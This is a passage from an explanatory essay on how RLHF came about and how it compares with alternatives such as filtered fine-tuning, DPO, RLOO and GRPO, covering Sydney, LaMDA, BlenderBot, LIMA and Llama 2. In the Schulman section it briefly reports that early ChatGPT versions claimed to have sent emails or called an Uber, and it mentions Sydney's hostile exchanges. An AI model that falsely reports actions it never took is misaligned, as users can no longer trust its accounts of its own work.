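His argument depends on how Microsoft trained Sydney, which outsiders had to guess. *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reports the guess of Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. Branwen supposed that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI before the RLHF work that went into ChatGPT, and had rushed it out ahead of Google. Willison had similar suspicions but called Branwen's comment speculation.

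Several facts fit the guess. A Microsoft engineer's long public description of Sydney's training did not mention reinforcement learning. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft that reducing inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time. Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, thought the warnings had proved right, because Microsoft limited responses per session shortly after the release. In March a Microsoft manager listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among the changes in an update, which may mean that the first version had no RLHF. Branwen later declared the guess confirmed, but this evidence is indirect, and the claim is best treated as a plausible guess.

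Even if Branwen was right, Sydney is a poor test of supervised fine-tuning. It used a version of GPT-4, and its prompt included web pages, some of them about Sydney. The Microsoft manager said some of the hostile exchanges occurred because the model lost track of who had said what in long conversations and simply continued the argument. A commenter under Christiano's essay thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. The commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early-2022 chatbot LaMDA did not, although neither had RLHF.

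Schulman's account also makes bizarre behaviour weaker evidence that a model was trained without reinforcement learning. He told Patel that OpenAI trained its first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 with the whole reinforcement learning system from its instruction-following work. He said they were sometimes amazing, but they also made things up a lot and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs".

A better defence of Habryka's position than Sydney is another commenter's guess that RLHF only modestly improves a model's good answers but does more to reduce how often it gives bad ones. Bad answers matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people. Tests on ordinary questions would mostly miss this benefit, because nobody in them is trying to provoke the model, and Scale's 250 restaurant and shop reviews could not have revealed it. The argument is reasonable,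 but the comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 neither support nor refute it.

### What Schulman thought OpenAI could have done without it

Schulman led the work on ChatGPT, so he knew more about its training than Christiano, who had left OpenAI almost two years before the release, or Habryka, who had never worked on it. He gives much of the credit to the chat format and the data.

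He told Patel that the instruction-following models had a badly defined task because they had to continue a text in a nice or helpful way, which confused both the labelers and the model. Everyone already had some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so labelers found conversations easier to judge and the model developed a more coherent personality. Small amounts of data could also have a large effect. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails or called an Uber, and about 30 examples of the assistant explaining that it couldn't do such things fixed most of this, even for abilities the examples did not cover.

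He also compared ChatGPT with an instruction-following model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released slightly earlier, which must be text-davinci-003. He said that this model with a chat interface would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. It was good at writing and poetry, as Scale had found, but worse than ChatGPT at sticking to facts and recognizing its limits. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so something else must have made ChatGPT better at these things, most likely the conversational data.

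Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman answered with his supervised alternative, repeated rounds in which people edit the model's outputs, but said that it would still have been non-trivial. The editing matters because a model has trouble perfectly fitting answers written entirely by people, however good they are. An edited version of the model's own answer should be easier to learn, since most of it is text the model was already likely to write.

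This proposal keeps, or nearly keeps, one of the three parts of reinforcement learning, because each round uses answers from the latest model. It drops the other two, the learned reward and PPO. Schulman therefore disagreed slightly with Christiano, who thought good dialogues would have been enough and did not mention a need to collect them in rounds.

Editing also has limits, though. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* tested summaries that combined a model's draft with human work. These were more accurate than the original drafts and contained less irrelevant material, but they left out more, and people rated them lower overall. The researchers suspected that the combined summaries did worse partly because they were shorter. The combined summaries did not beat GPT-4's on overall quality either. Editors in 2022 would probably have helped GPT-3.5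 more, because it was a weaker model and made more mistakes. But as models improve, fewer people can make an answer better by rewriting it, while many can still say which of two answers they prefer.

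## What laboratories without these researchers chose

Before ChatGPT gave them a reason to copy OpenAI, laboratories with no ties to its researchers made choices that fit neither explanation well. Translation and summarization researchers used reinforcement learning on text before OpenAI did, and some of them learned the reward from people. If OpenAI used the method mainly because of its own past, researchers with a different past should have chosen something else. But by 2022 Google and Meta had large chatbots and plenty of human ratings, and they improved those chatbots without reinforcement learning, which they should have arrived at by themselves if it was clearly the best way to train an assistant.

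### Reinforcement learning on text before OpenAI

Researchers usually score machine translation with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU isn't differentiable, so ordinary training can't maximise it directly, but reinforcement learning can. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes how Google tried this on English-to-French translation. Google trained models in the usual way for about six days, continued with reinforcement learning for about three more, and combined eight of the resulting models.

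| English to French | BLEU | Human rating, from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score, but human raters saw no improvement in the translations. Google's team noted that people had rated only 500 sentences and that the gain in BLEU was small, but it also suspected that BLEU was a poor measure of quality. The team did not use reinforcement learning in its experiments on the far larger data behind Google Translate.

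When a reward is bad, researchers can learn a better one from people. A month after OpenAI's backflip paper, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained translation models on noisy ratings produced by a program. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had sixteen students rate 800 translations from 1 to 5 and fourteen others choose between pairs of them. They trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the pairs, the second with the same formula InstructGPT later used. Reinforcement learning with the ratings model raised BLEU by more than a point. That model was also more accurate than the one trained on pairs, so ratings were a reasonable alternative to the comparisons OpenAI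 relied on.

Kreutzer and colleagues cited the backflip paper, but they were mainly building on earlier work on translation, including their own. They were also trying to explain why an online retailer's system had learned little from 148,000 star ratings that users gave to translated product titles. They suspected that the ratings were unreliable. OpenAI had much the same problem with its labelers in 2019.

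*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) is the closest parallel to OpenAI's work and came out in the same month as OpenAI's first paper on language. The usual reward for summaries was ROUGE, but Böhm and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the summaries it scored as good were not good according to people. They learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used reinforcement learning to train summarizers against it. People rated their summaries above those of the best supervised systems and of systems trained on ROUGE.

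So by 2019, groups outside OpenAI had combined a learned reward with reinforcement learning on text. But they worked on single tasks with small models and had nothing like GPT-3 to turn into an assistant. OpenAI also had some connection to this research through Ryan Lowe, later a team lead on InstructGPT, who had co-written a 2017 paper with academic researchers on reinforcement learning for translation and similar tasks.

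### Doubts about what the reward did

Other language researchers were less impressed. Wu, Tian and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, used reinforcement learning to help set a record on Chinese-to-English translation in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), but warned that its instability made it hard to use in large systems. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues doubted that the improvements came from the reward at all. When they gave every output the same reward, the model changed in much the same way as it did with a real reward.

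That sounds impossible, because a constant reward contains no information. With a reward of 1 for everything, the average REINFORCE update is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0.$$

But individual updates are lopsided. If a word has a probability of 0.7, the model samples it seven times in ten, and each time the raw score behind its probability rises by 0.3 of a step. The other three times, the score falls by 0.7 of a step. The average change is zero, but most updates raise the score of the word the model already preferred. In practice, training made the model more confident in its first choices, and that alone can improve translations a little. With a real reward, Choshen and colleagues raised BLEU only from 30.31 to 30.73.

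They also simulated how fast training could move a better word up the model's ranking. The word became the first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started second. In their translation system, when the first choice was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only a model that was already nearly right.

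Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* with experiments in which the model had more to learn. They adapted a model trained on one kind of text to another kind.

| Training on the new kind of text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, same reward for everything | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU as the reward | 22.62 |
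| REINFORCE, BLEU minus the average reward | 24.53 |
| A related method that compares five samples per sentence | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human translations | 29.38 |

The reward mattered here. Subtracting the average reward helped because it turned poor translations into negative examples, which filtered fine-tuning never uses. Supervised fine-tuning still did best, but it needed human translations of the new text, while reinforcement learning used only scores. On the kind of text the model had already been trained on, no method gained more than about 0.6 points.

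This dispute helps explain why language researchers did not rush to use reinforcement learning on their chatbots. By 2019 a translation specialist had good reason to expect small gains and unstable training, while OpenAI's group, with its background in games and robots, had seen reinforcement learning produce backflips. But if Choshen and colleagues were right that the method needs a nearly correct model, its prospects improved with every larger language model. The doubts of 2019 would then have been a poor basis for predicting what it would do for GPT-3. The need for a nearly correct model would also fit the failure of Christiano's 2017 prototype.

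### Google's chatbot

Google created FLAN, the instruction collection that OpenAI used for one of its InstructGPT baselines. In 2021 its researchers fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on about 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions. They wanted the model to handle standard language tasks without examples in the prompt, and supervised fine-tuning was the obvious method because the datasets already had answers.

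LaMDA is a better test, because Google collected human judgments of what the model said. As Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe, paid workers chatted with the model, and others marked each reply as sensible or not, specific or not, interesting or not, and safe or not. The same network learned to write replies and to predict these marks. In use, it wrote several candidate replies, dropped those it predicted were unsafe, and gave the user the one with the highest value of

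$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

This is best-of-n with a learned reward, trained on ratings of single replies, whereas OpenAI had used comparisons. Google's team then used the same predictions to filter 2.5 million turns of public dialogue down to 800,000 good ones, and fine-tuned the model on those. This second step is filtered fine-tuning, except that the text came from the training data rather than from the model. LaMDA therefore used a learned reward, but not on-policy training data or PPO.

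To make LaMDA more accurate, workers looked up its claims with a search tool and rewrote its replies, and the model learned to imitate both. Schulman later said that a similar method could have nearly produced ChatGPT. LaMDA's training worked fairly well. People judged 92.3 percent of the finished model's replies sensible, and outside sources supported 73.2 percent of the replies that made factual claims. The model's replies were more interesting than the paid workers' replies, though Thoppilan and colleagues thought the workers had little incentive to try.

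LaMDA took its method of sampling several replies and ranking them from Meena, Google's 2020 chatbot, along with two of the qualities it measured. At least three of LaMDA's authors, including Quoc Le, had also worked on the 2016 translation system, where reinforcement learning raised the score but did not improve the translations. We can only guess whether this result discouraged anyone, but Google had people who had seen reinforcement learning applied to text, so a shortage of skill is not a good explanation for why LaMDA did not use it.

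### Meta's chatbot and DeepMind's

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. Meta fine-tuned it on many dialogue datasets, with separate training for steps such as writing a search query or recalling what the user had said earlier.

A companion study, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, asked how best to learn from users. People held more than 14,000 conversations with Meta's models. They marked each reply as good or bad, explained what was wrong, and supplied a better search query, source or reply. The team compared several ways of using this:

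- fine-tuning on the corrected replies;
- best-of-n, with a reward model trained on the good and bad marks;
- filtered fine-tuning with the same reward model;
- DIRECTOR, which gives the language model a second output that estimates, for every possible next word, whether it would lead to a bad reply.

DIRECTOR multiplies its two outputs as it writes. If the language model gives a repetitive word a probability of 0.6 and a fresh one 0.3, and the second output rates them 0.2 and 0.9, the products are 0.12 and 0.27, so DIRECTOR favors the fresh word. Because the second output is also trained on bad replies, DIRECTOR learns from negative examples without reinforcement learning.

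Using the good and bad marks, DIRECTOR did better than either use of the reward model. Combining DIRECTOR with the more detailed corrections gave the best results. The reward model had only 311 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the chatbots it scored, so a larger one might have done better.

Both Meta papers cite InstructGPT and Anthropic's work of April 2022, so Meta's researchers knew of RLHF. Xu and colleagues do not include PPO among the methods they describe. DIRECTOR, the method that performed best, was a recent Meta invention, and its first author, Kushal Arora, was on the team that ran the comparison. Meta's choice of its own method looks a lot like OpenAI's attachment to PPO, although Meta did publish a comparison with simpler methods.

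DeepMind did use reinforcement learning from human preferences before ChatGPT. It trained GopherCite to answer questions with supporting quotations, and Sparrow to hold a conversation while obeying a list of rules. But Irving had moved there from OpenAI and co-wrote both papers, and DeepMind staff had worked on human preferences since the backflip paper. Both projects used A2C rather than PPO. A2C derived from DeepMind's own work, and the 2017 team had applied it to Atari games. The two laboratories shared the idea of learning from preferences, but each used an algorithm that came from its own research, which is some of the clearest evidence that local habit decided the algorithm.

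None of these is a perfect comparison with InstructGPT, because Google and Meta wanted a good conversation partner, while OpenAI wanted a model that would follow customers' instructions. A team that mostly needs sensible, safe replies may reasonably be satisfied with a filter.

### A thousand examples and no reinforcement learning

After ChatGPT, every laboratory choosing a method knew about reinforcement learning from human feedback. The InstructGPT paper described the method and many of the settings, OpenAI and Anthropic had released human comparisons, and free software such as TRL and trlX let anyone with enough hardware run PPO on a language model. Researchers had already brought the method to DeepMind and Anthropic when they were hired there. Each of these made the method easier for the next laboratory to adopt, so, as in Arthur's model, its popularity after 2022 is weak evidence of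 its merit.

In *LIMA*, Meta researchers Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, taking 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and writing most of the rest themselves in the style of a helpful assistant. They hypothesized that a model learns almost everything it knows from predicting text, and that further training mainly teaches it which style to use. For each of 300 prompts, people then compared one answer from this model with one from another model.

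| LIMA's opponent | LIMA's answer better or about equal | Opponent's answer better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Google's Bard | 58% | 42% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |

The last row is striking because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO. But LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method. A fair test would have applied RLHF to LLaMA as well. LIMA did better than a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. This comparison is more useful because the base model was the same, and it shows a small set of good examples beating a large set of mediocre ones. In a test on a smaller model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. OpenAI may therefore have been able to improve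 its supervised baselines without more data.

LIMA also used more human judgment than its description suggests. The researchers selected the 400 Stack Exchange answers in its training data using ratings from the site's users. Each was the top answer to a popular question and had a score of at least 10.

Zhou and colleagues also found weaknesses. Of 50 answers they checked, half were excellent, but six failed to do what the prompt asked. The training data contained just 13 examples about harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. This fits the guess, from the argument over Sydney, that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, but it may equally mean that 13 examples were too few. Some of the test prompts came from a second group of the paper's authors,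 who had been in contact with the first, so they may have resembled the training data more than an outsider's prompts would.

### Llama 2's late turn to PPO

Two months later Meta released an assistant that did use PPO. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that many members of the team had at first preferred supervised data, because a written answer gives a model more to learn from than a choice between two, and because reinforcement learning seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. The team collected 27,540 written examples, compared 180 of them with the model's own output, and found that the model was often about as good as the people. They decided that annotators' time would be better used comparing answers, and eventually collected over 1.4 million comparisons.

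They added new comparisons every week and trained five successive versions. Up to the fourth, they used only what they called rejection sampling, which meant fine-tuning the model in rounds on outputs selected by a reward model. After that, they ran PPO on a model already fine-tuned this way.

The third version, trained only on filtered samples from the second, got worse at writing rhymes. The team fixed this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier rounds. Even so, Meta's reward models already scored the third version above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, before any PPO. Those scores probably favoured Meta's model, since it had been trained to raise them. In human comparisons, the finished 70-billion-parameter model was about even with ChatGPT, winning 36 percent of the time and tying 31.5 percent of the time.

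*Llama 2* explains why its team came to favor reinforcement learning, a term it uses for both rejection sampling and PPO. It calls reinforcement learning highly effective, particularly for its cost and speed. It also argues that annotators differ a lot in how well they write but less in which answer they prefer, that imitation copies bad demonstrations, and that people can judge writing they could not have produced. These are all reasons to learn a reward from comparisons, which helps filtered fine-tuning, such as rejection sampling, as much as it helps PPO. The main reason the paper gives for choosing PPO in particular is that it was "the standard in RLHF literature".

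Meta's debts to OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to trace:

- The basic loss for the reward models came from the InstructGPT paper, to which Meta added a margin for strong preferences.
- The PPO stage followed OpenAI's summarization paper of 2020, KL penalty included.
- The clip was 0.2, the value that had worked best on simulated robots in 2017.
- The training data for the reward models included comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had published, about 356,000 of which were available.

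PPO was also fast enough to be practical by then. After the engineers fixed a twentyfold slowdown in generating text, each step on the largest model took about 330 seconds. The team ran between 200 and 400 steps, so a run took between 18 and 37 hours.

Later evidence supports Meta's early preference for the filter. In 2025, Xiong, Yao and colleagues found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training only on a model's correct answers was competitive with PPO on reasoning tasks. However, a program can check the answers to those tasks, so the result may not carry over to training with a learned reward.

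### Was it bound to happen?

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". He said his group had done it before it mattered commercially, and someone else would have done it once it did. He thought that if other laboratories never adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well, not that nobody had tried.

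Habryka replied that, apart from Anthropic, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up an RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Evidence of RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced would persuade him. He put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

Habryka is largely right about the full method. Among the large laboratories, only DeepMind comes close to being a counterexample, and it doesn't count by Habryka's own standard because Irving moved there. But he is wrong if a pipeline means collecting people's judgments, training a model to predict them, and using the predictions to improve a chatbot. Google had done that by January 2022 and Meta by August, and neither needed anyone from OpenAI.

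Google and Meta may not have used PPO because few people would have thought to do it without OpenAI's group. Or it may be that nobody else yet had a product that needed it, and their simpler methods were good enough for a research demonstration. Habryka recalled that Christiano had once made a version of the second argument, saying that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial use, people who cared about capabilities would already be working on it. Neither explanation could be tested after ChatGPT came out, because every laboratory then knew what OpenAI had done and how well it had sold.

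Christiano's prediction is also hard to refute, because he could say that RLHF was inevitable if laboratories adopt it and that the substitutes were good enough if they don't. Only a long period in which laboratories served bad assistants and tried neither RLHF nor a substitute would count against the prediction.

Google and Meta provide at most two independent cases. Suppose that a well-informed laboratory with human ratings would choose reinforcement learning with probability $q$. The chance that two such laboratories both choose something else is $(1-q)^2$, which is 4 percent if $q$ is 0.8 and 25 percent if it is 0.5. The two cases therefore make it unlikely that reinforcement learning was the obvious choice in 2022, but they are consistent with a laboratory being as likely to choose it as not. The two choices may not have been independent, because Xu and colleagues say that their filtered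 fine-tuning resembled LaMDA's.

The sample is better evidence about the separate parts of the method. Every group that gathered large numbers of human judgments of its model's answers also trained a model to predict them, whatever the group's history. The groups differed in what they did next, and tended to use whatever their own colleagues had built. Llama 2's team, which had no in-house method to favor, spent most of its project on the cruder substitute that Christiano had in mind, then added reinforcement learning, which he had said was coming anyway.

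## What later comparisons say about each part of the method

From 2023 on, open base models and public preference data let outsiders run comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had not published. The outsiders used much smaller models than InstructGPT, and usually had GPT-4 judge the answers instead of people. But their experiments separate the effects of the reward, the sampling and the PPO update far better than those of 2019 to 2022 did. They support the learned reward most and PPO least, although the training data often mattered more than either.

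### PPO without its safeguards

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), most of them at the AI company Cohere, argued that PPO was designed for a problem that language models rarely have. In traditional reinforcement learning, training usually starts from a random network. Rewards then vary wildly from one attempt to the next, and a single large update can do lasting damage. PPO's value network steadies the estimates, and its clip keeps the updates small. But a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible next words. The researchers suspected that training such a model would be stable without these safeguards, so they tested removing parts of PPO.

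They first tested how much PPO should rely on its value network's forecasts, which $\lambda$ controls. At 0, a token's advantage depends on how the forecast changed after that token. At 1, it depends on the reward the finished answer earned. They tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the trained model's reward rose with $\lambda$, so relying on the forecasts did more harm than good. Then they switched off the clip, which had affected less than 5 percent of the loss, and saw no meaningful difference.

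Finally, they stopped giving separate credit to each token and treated the whole answer as one choice with one reward. Schulman had described question answering in much the same way, and translation researchers had been doing this since 2017. One of those researchers, Julia Kreutzer, is an author of *Back to Basics*. REINFORCE can then compare each answer's reward with a running average of past rewards or, if it samples $k$ answers to the same prompt, with the average of the others:

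$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ after the KL penalty. This version is called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO).

The team also ran filtered fine-tuning in rounds, keeping only the best of $k$ samples for each prompt. OpenAI had never published this comparison. All the methods except DPO used the same reward model, and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers.

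| How often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer | Reddit summaries | Dialogue, Pythia base model | Dialogue, Llama base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, 2 samples | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
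| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Filtered fine-tuning beat PPO in every column, and RLOO beat filtered fine-tuning in every column, by an average of 5 points with two samples and 2 points with four. Reinforcement learning therefore had a modest advantage over filtering, though not with PPO. RLOO was also less affected than filtered fine-tuning when the team added random noise to the rewards. If the filter picks a wrong answer, the model is trained to imitate it, whereas RLOO learns from every sample.

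However, PPO trailed by so much that the algorithm seems unlikely to be the only cause. In the last column, its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, or about a dozen words, compared with 47 tokens for REINFORCE and 104 for DPO. Answers that short probably mean the training run went badly.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much a good setup can improve results. They trained a 34-billion-parameter code model with PPO and tested it on APPS, a collection of programming problems. The scores are for the easiest of three difficulty levels, with five attempts at each problem.

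| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| and advantages rescaled within each batch | 38.1% |
| and larger batches | 42.3% |
| and a reference model that slowly follows the model in training | 44.4% |

PPO either halved the model's score or produced the best result in the table, depending on these changes. Xu and colleagues say that the first two were common practice among reinforcement learning researchers, and they credit the third to the InstructGPT paper. This is strong evidence that practical skill with PPO was valuable. A laboratory with this skill would see reinforcement learning work, while one without it might run PPO once, get 18 percent and give up. But the result also gives newcomers a reason to choose a method that is easier to get right.

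OpenAI could also have chosen REINFORCE or its leave-one-out version, since both were available before InstructGPT. REINFORCE dates from 1992, and Lambert cites a 2019 paper for the leave-one-out version. But OpenAI already had a working PPO system by then, and the drawback of using it was probably more the extra memory and engineering time than any loss in model quality.

### GRPO and the value network

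DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published the best-known replacement for PPO in 2024. It is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model tries a maths problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token of the right answer has an advantage of $+1.73$, and each token of the wrong ones has $-0.58$. RLOO would give $+1$ and $-0.33$, which are the same numbers on a different scale. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

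GRPO originally kept PPO's clip and a KL penalty, so it is essentially PPO with a group average in place of the value network. This saves memory and computation, since the value network is often as large as the model itself. DAPO and GSPO, two algorithms from 2025 that Lambert also cites, have no value network either.

Ashvin Nair, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before joining the programming software company Cursor, discussed this change in a December 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. He did his doctorate in reinforcement learning between 2017 and 2022, when many people in the field were excited about value functions and off-policy learning. He said this work "hasn't really panned out". In his view, researchers had kept adding and tuning settings, often without meaning to, until their methods fitted the benchmarks. Simple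 methods with fewer settings carried over better to new problems.

PPO is a mixture by this standard, since it has a value function but trains on nearly fresh samples. The fresh sampling has lasted better than the value function. Every two hours, Cursor uses online reinforcement learning to update the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, according to Latent Space. The largest companies publish few details of their algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic still uses PPO in its 2017 form. Nair thought the major laboratories had converged on similar approaches.

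### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO goes further than GRPO and removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. It starts from the policy that maximises the RLHF objective,

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

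$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it. But the formula for human preferences uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss, with the model in training $\pi_\phi$ in place of $\pi^{*}$, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

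The language model now serves as its own reward model. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the preferred answer about 150 times more likely than under the starting model, and the rejected answer about 150 times less likely. The log ratios are $+5$ and $-5$, so the implied gap in reward is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which gives a predicted 73 percent chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. Training works like ordinary classification on a fixed set of pairs, and anyone who can do SFT can do it.

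DPO has a weakness that Xu and colleagues illustrate with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. People have compared only the first two, and preferred the first. If the trained model gives the first answer probability $a$ and the second probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right).$$

This is lowest whenever $b = 0$, whatever $a$ is. A model that gives the first answer 10 percent of the time and the third, which might be gibberish, 90 percent of the time therefore has the lowest possible loss. RLHF rules this out because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the starting model never gives. Real language models give almost every answer some tiny probability, so this protection is weaker in practice. But PPO, unlike DPO, samples the model's answers during training and can penalise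 the strange ones.

### PPO and DPO on the same data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the fairest comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which Lambert co-wrote. They trained one supervised model of 13 billion parameters with each method on the same preference data, repeated this for five datasets, and averaged the results over 11 tests of skills such as coding, reasoning and following instructions. The supervised model scored 56.8 before this training.

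| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, votes by members of the public | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Stack Exchange, votes on answers | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar, judgments by AI | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback, judgments by AI on separate qualities | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points. Moving from the worst dataset to the best added 6.3 points with either method, so the choice of data mattered about nine times as much as the choice of algorithm. A laboratory with a limited budget would have done better to spend it on preference data than on getting PPO to work. Schulman had said the same about his own experience.

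Some of the individual differences were larger than the average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness, where it did worse with four of the five datasets. The truthfulness result counts slightly against Schulman's argument that truthfulness favours methods that score a model's own answers. It doesn't refute the argument, because the reward models in these runs may simply have preferred confident answers.

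PPO also made poor use of a better reward model. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. With best-of-16, the larger model raised the gain over the supervised model from 5.8 points to 10.3 on the tests that require written answers. With PPO, it raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. OpenAI had seen something similar in its web search project, where best-of-n made better use of a reward model than PPO did. But PPO, unlike DPO, can train on prompts that nobody has labelled. When Ivison and colleagues used PPO with the larger reward model and prompts from a set of school maths problems, the model's score on new problems of that kind rose from 46 to 62 percent.

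Xu and colleagues found larger gaps. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42 percent of the time and the DPO model's 30 percent, with the rest ties. When they ran DPO on the model's own samples, labelled by a reward model, PPO's lead narrowed to 36 percent against 28. In a separate experiment on safety, both methods started from the same supervised model. DPO trained on fixed pairs gave safe answers 72 percent of the time, while PPO nearly always did. DPO caught up after two rounds of new samples, but the resulting models were considerably less helpful than PPO's. This suggests that much of PPO's safety advantage came from training on the model's own answers, scored by a reward model, which DPO can also do.

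On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, the PPO model solved 22.4 percent when allowed 1,000 attempts and ten final submissions per problem. The supervised model solved 15.2 percent, DPO in rounds 3.2 percent, and DPO on fixed pairs none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code. Such a collapse, like PPO's very short answers in the Cohere experiments, is poor evidence of how two methods typically differ. But it fits the example with the third answer, because DPO trained here only on solutions from the dataset, not on the model's own.

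### Why a separate judge helps

It is odd that a reward model helps at all, since DPO uses the same comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the only human information in RLHF is in those comparisons. Turning them into a reward model can lose some of that information but cannot add any. Sampling new answers adds no human judgments either, because the reward model supplies the scores.

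They first prove that, under ideal conditions, the detour through a reward model makes no difference. Any policy $\pi$ defines a reward function that scores an answer by its log-probability under $\pi$, $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x)$. Suppose that the reward models to choose from are exactly these functions, that training always finds the optimum, and, for simplicity, that $\beta = 1$ and a bonus for varied answers replaces the KL penalty.

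1. RLHF picks the reward $\hat{r}$ that makes people's choices most probable. By assumption, $\hat{r} = \log\hat{\pi}$ for some policy $\hat{\pi}$.
2. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the best reward plus bonus, which is proportional to $e^{\hat{r}}$.
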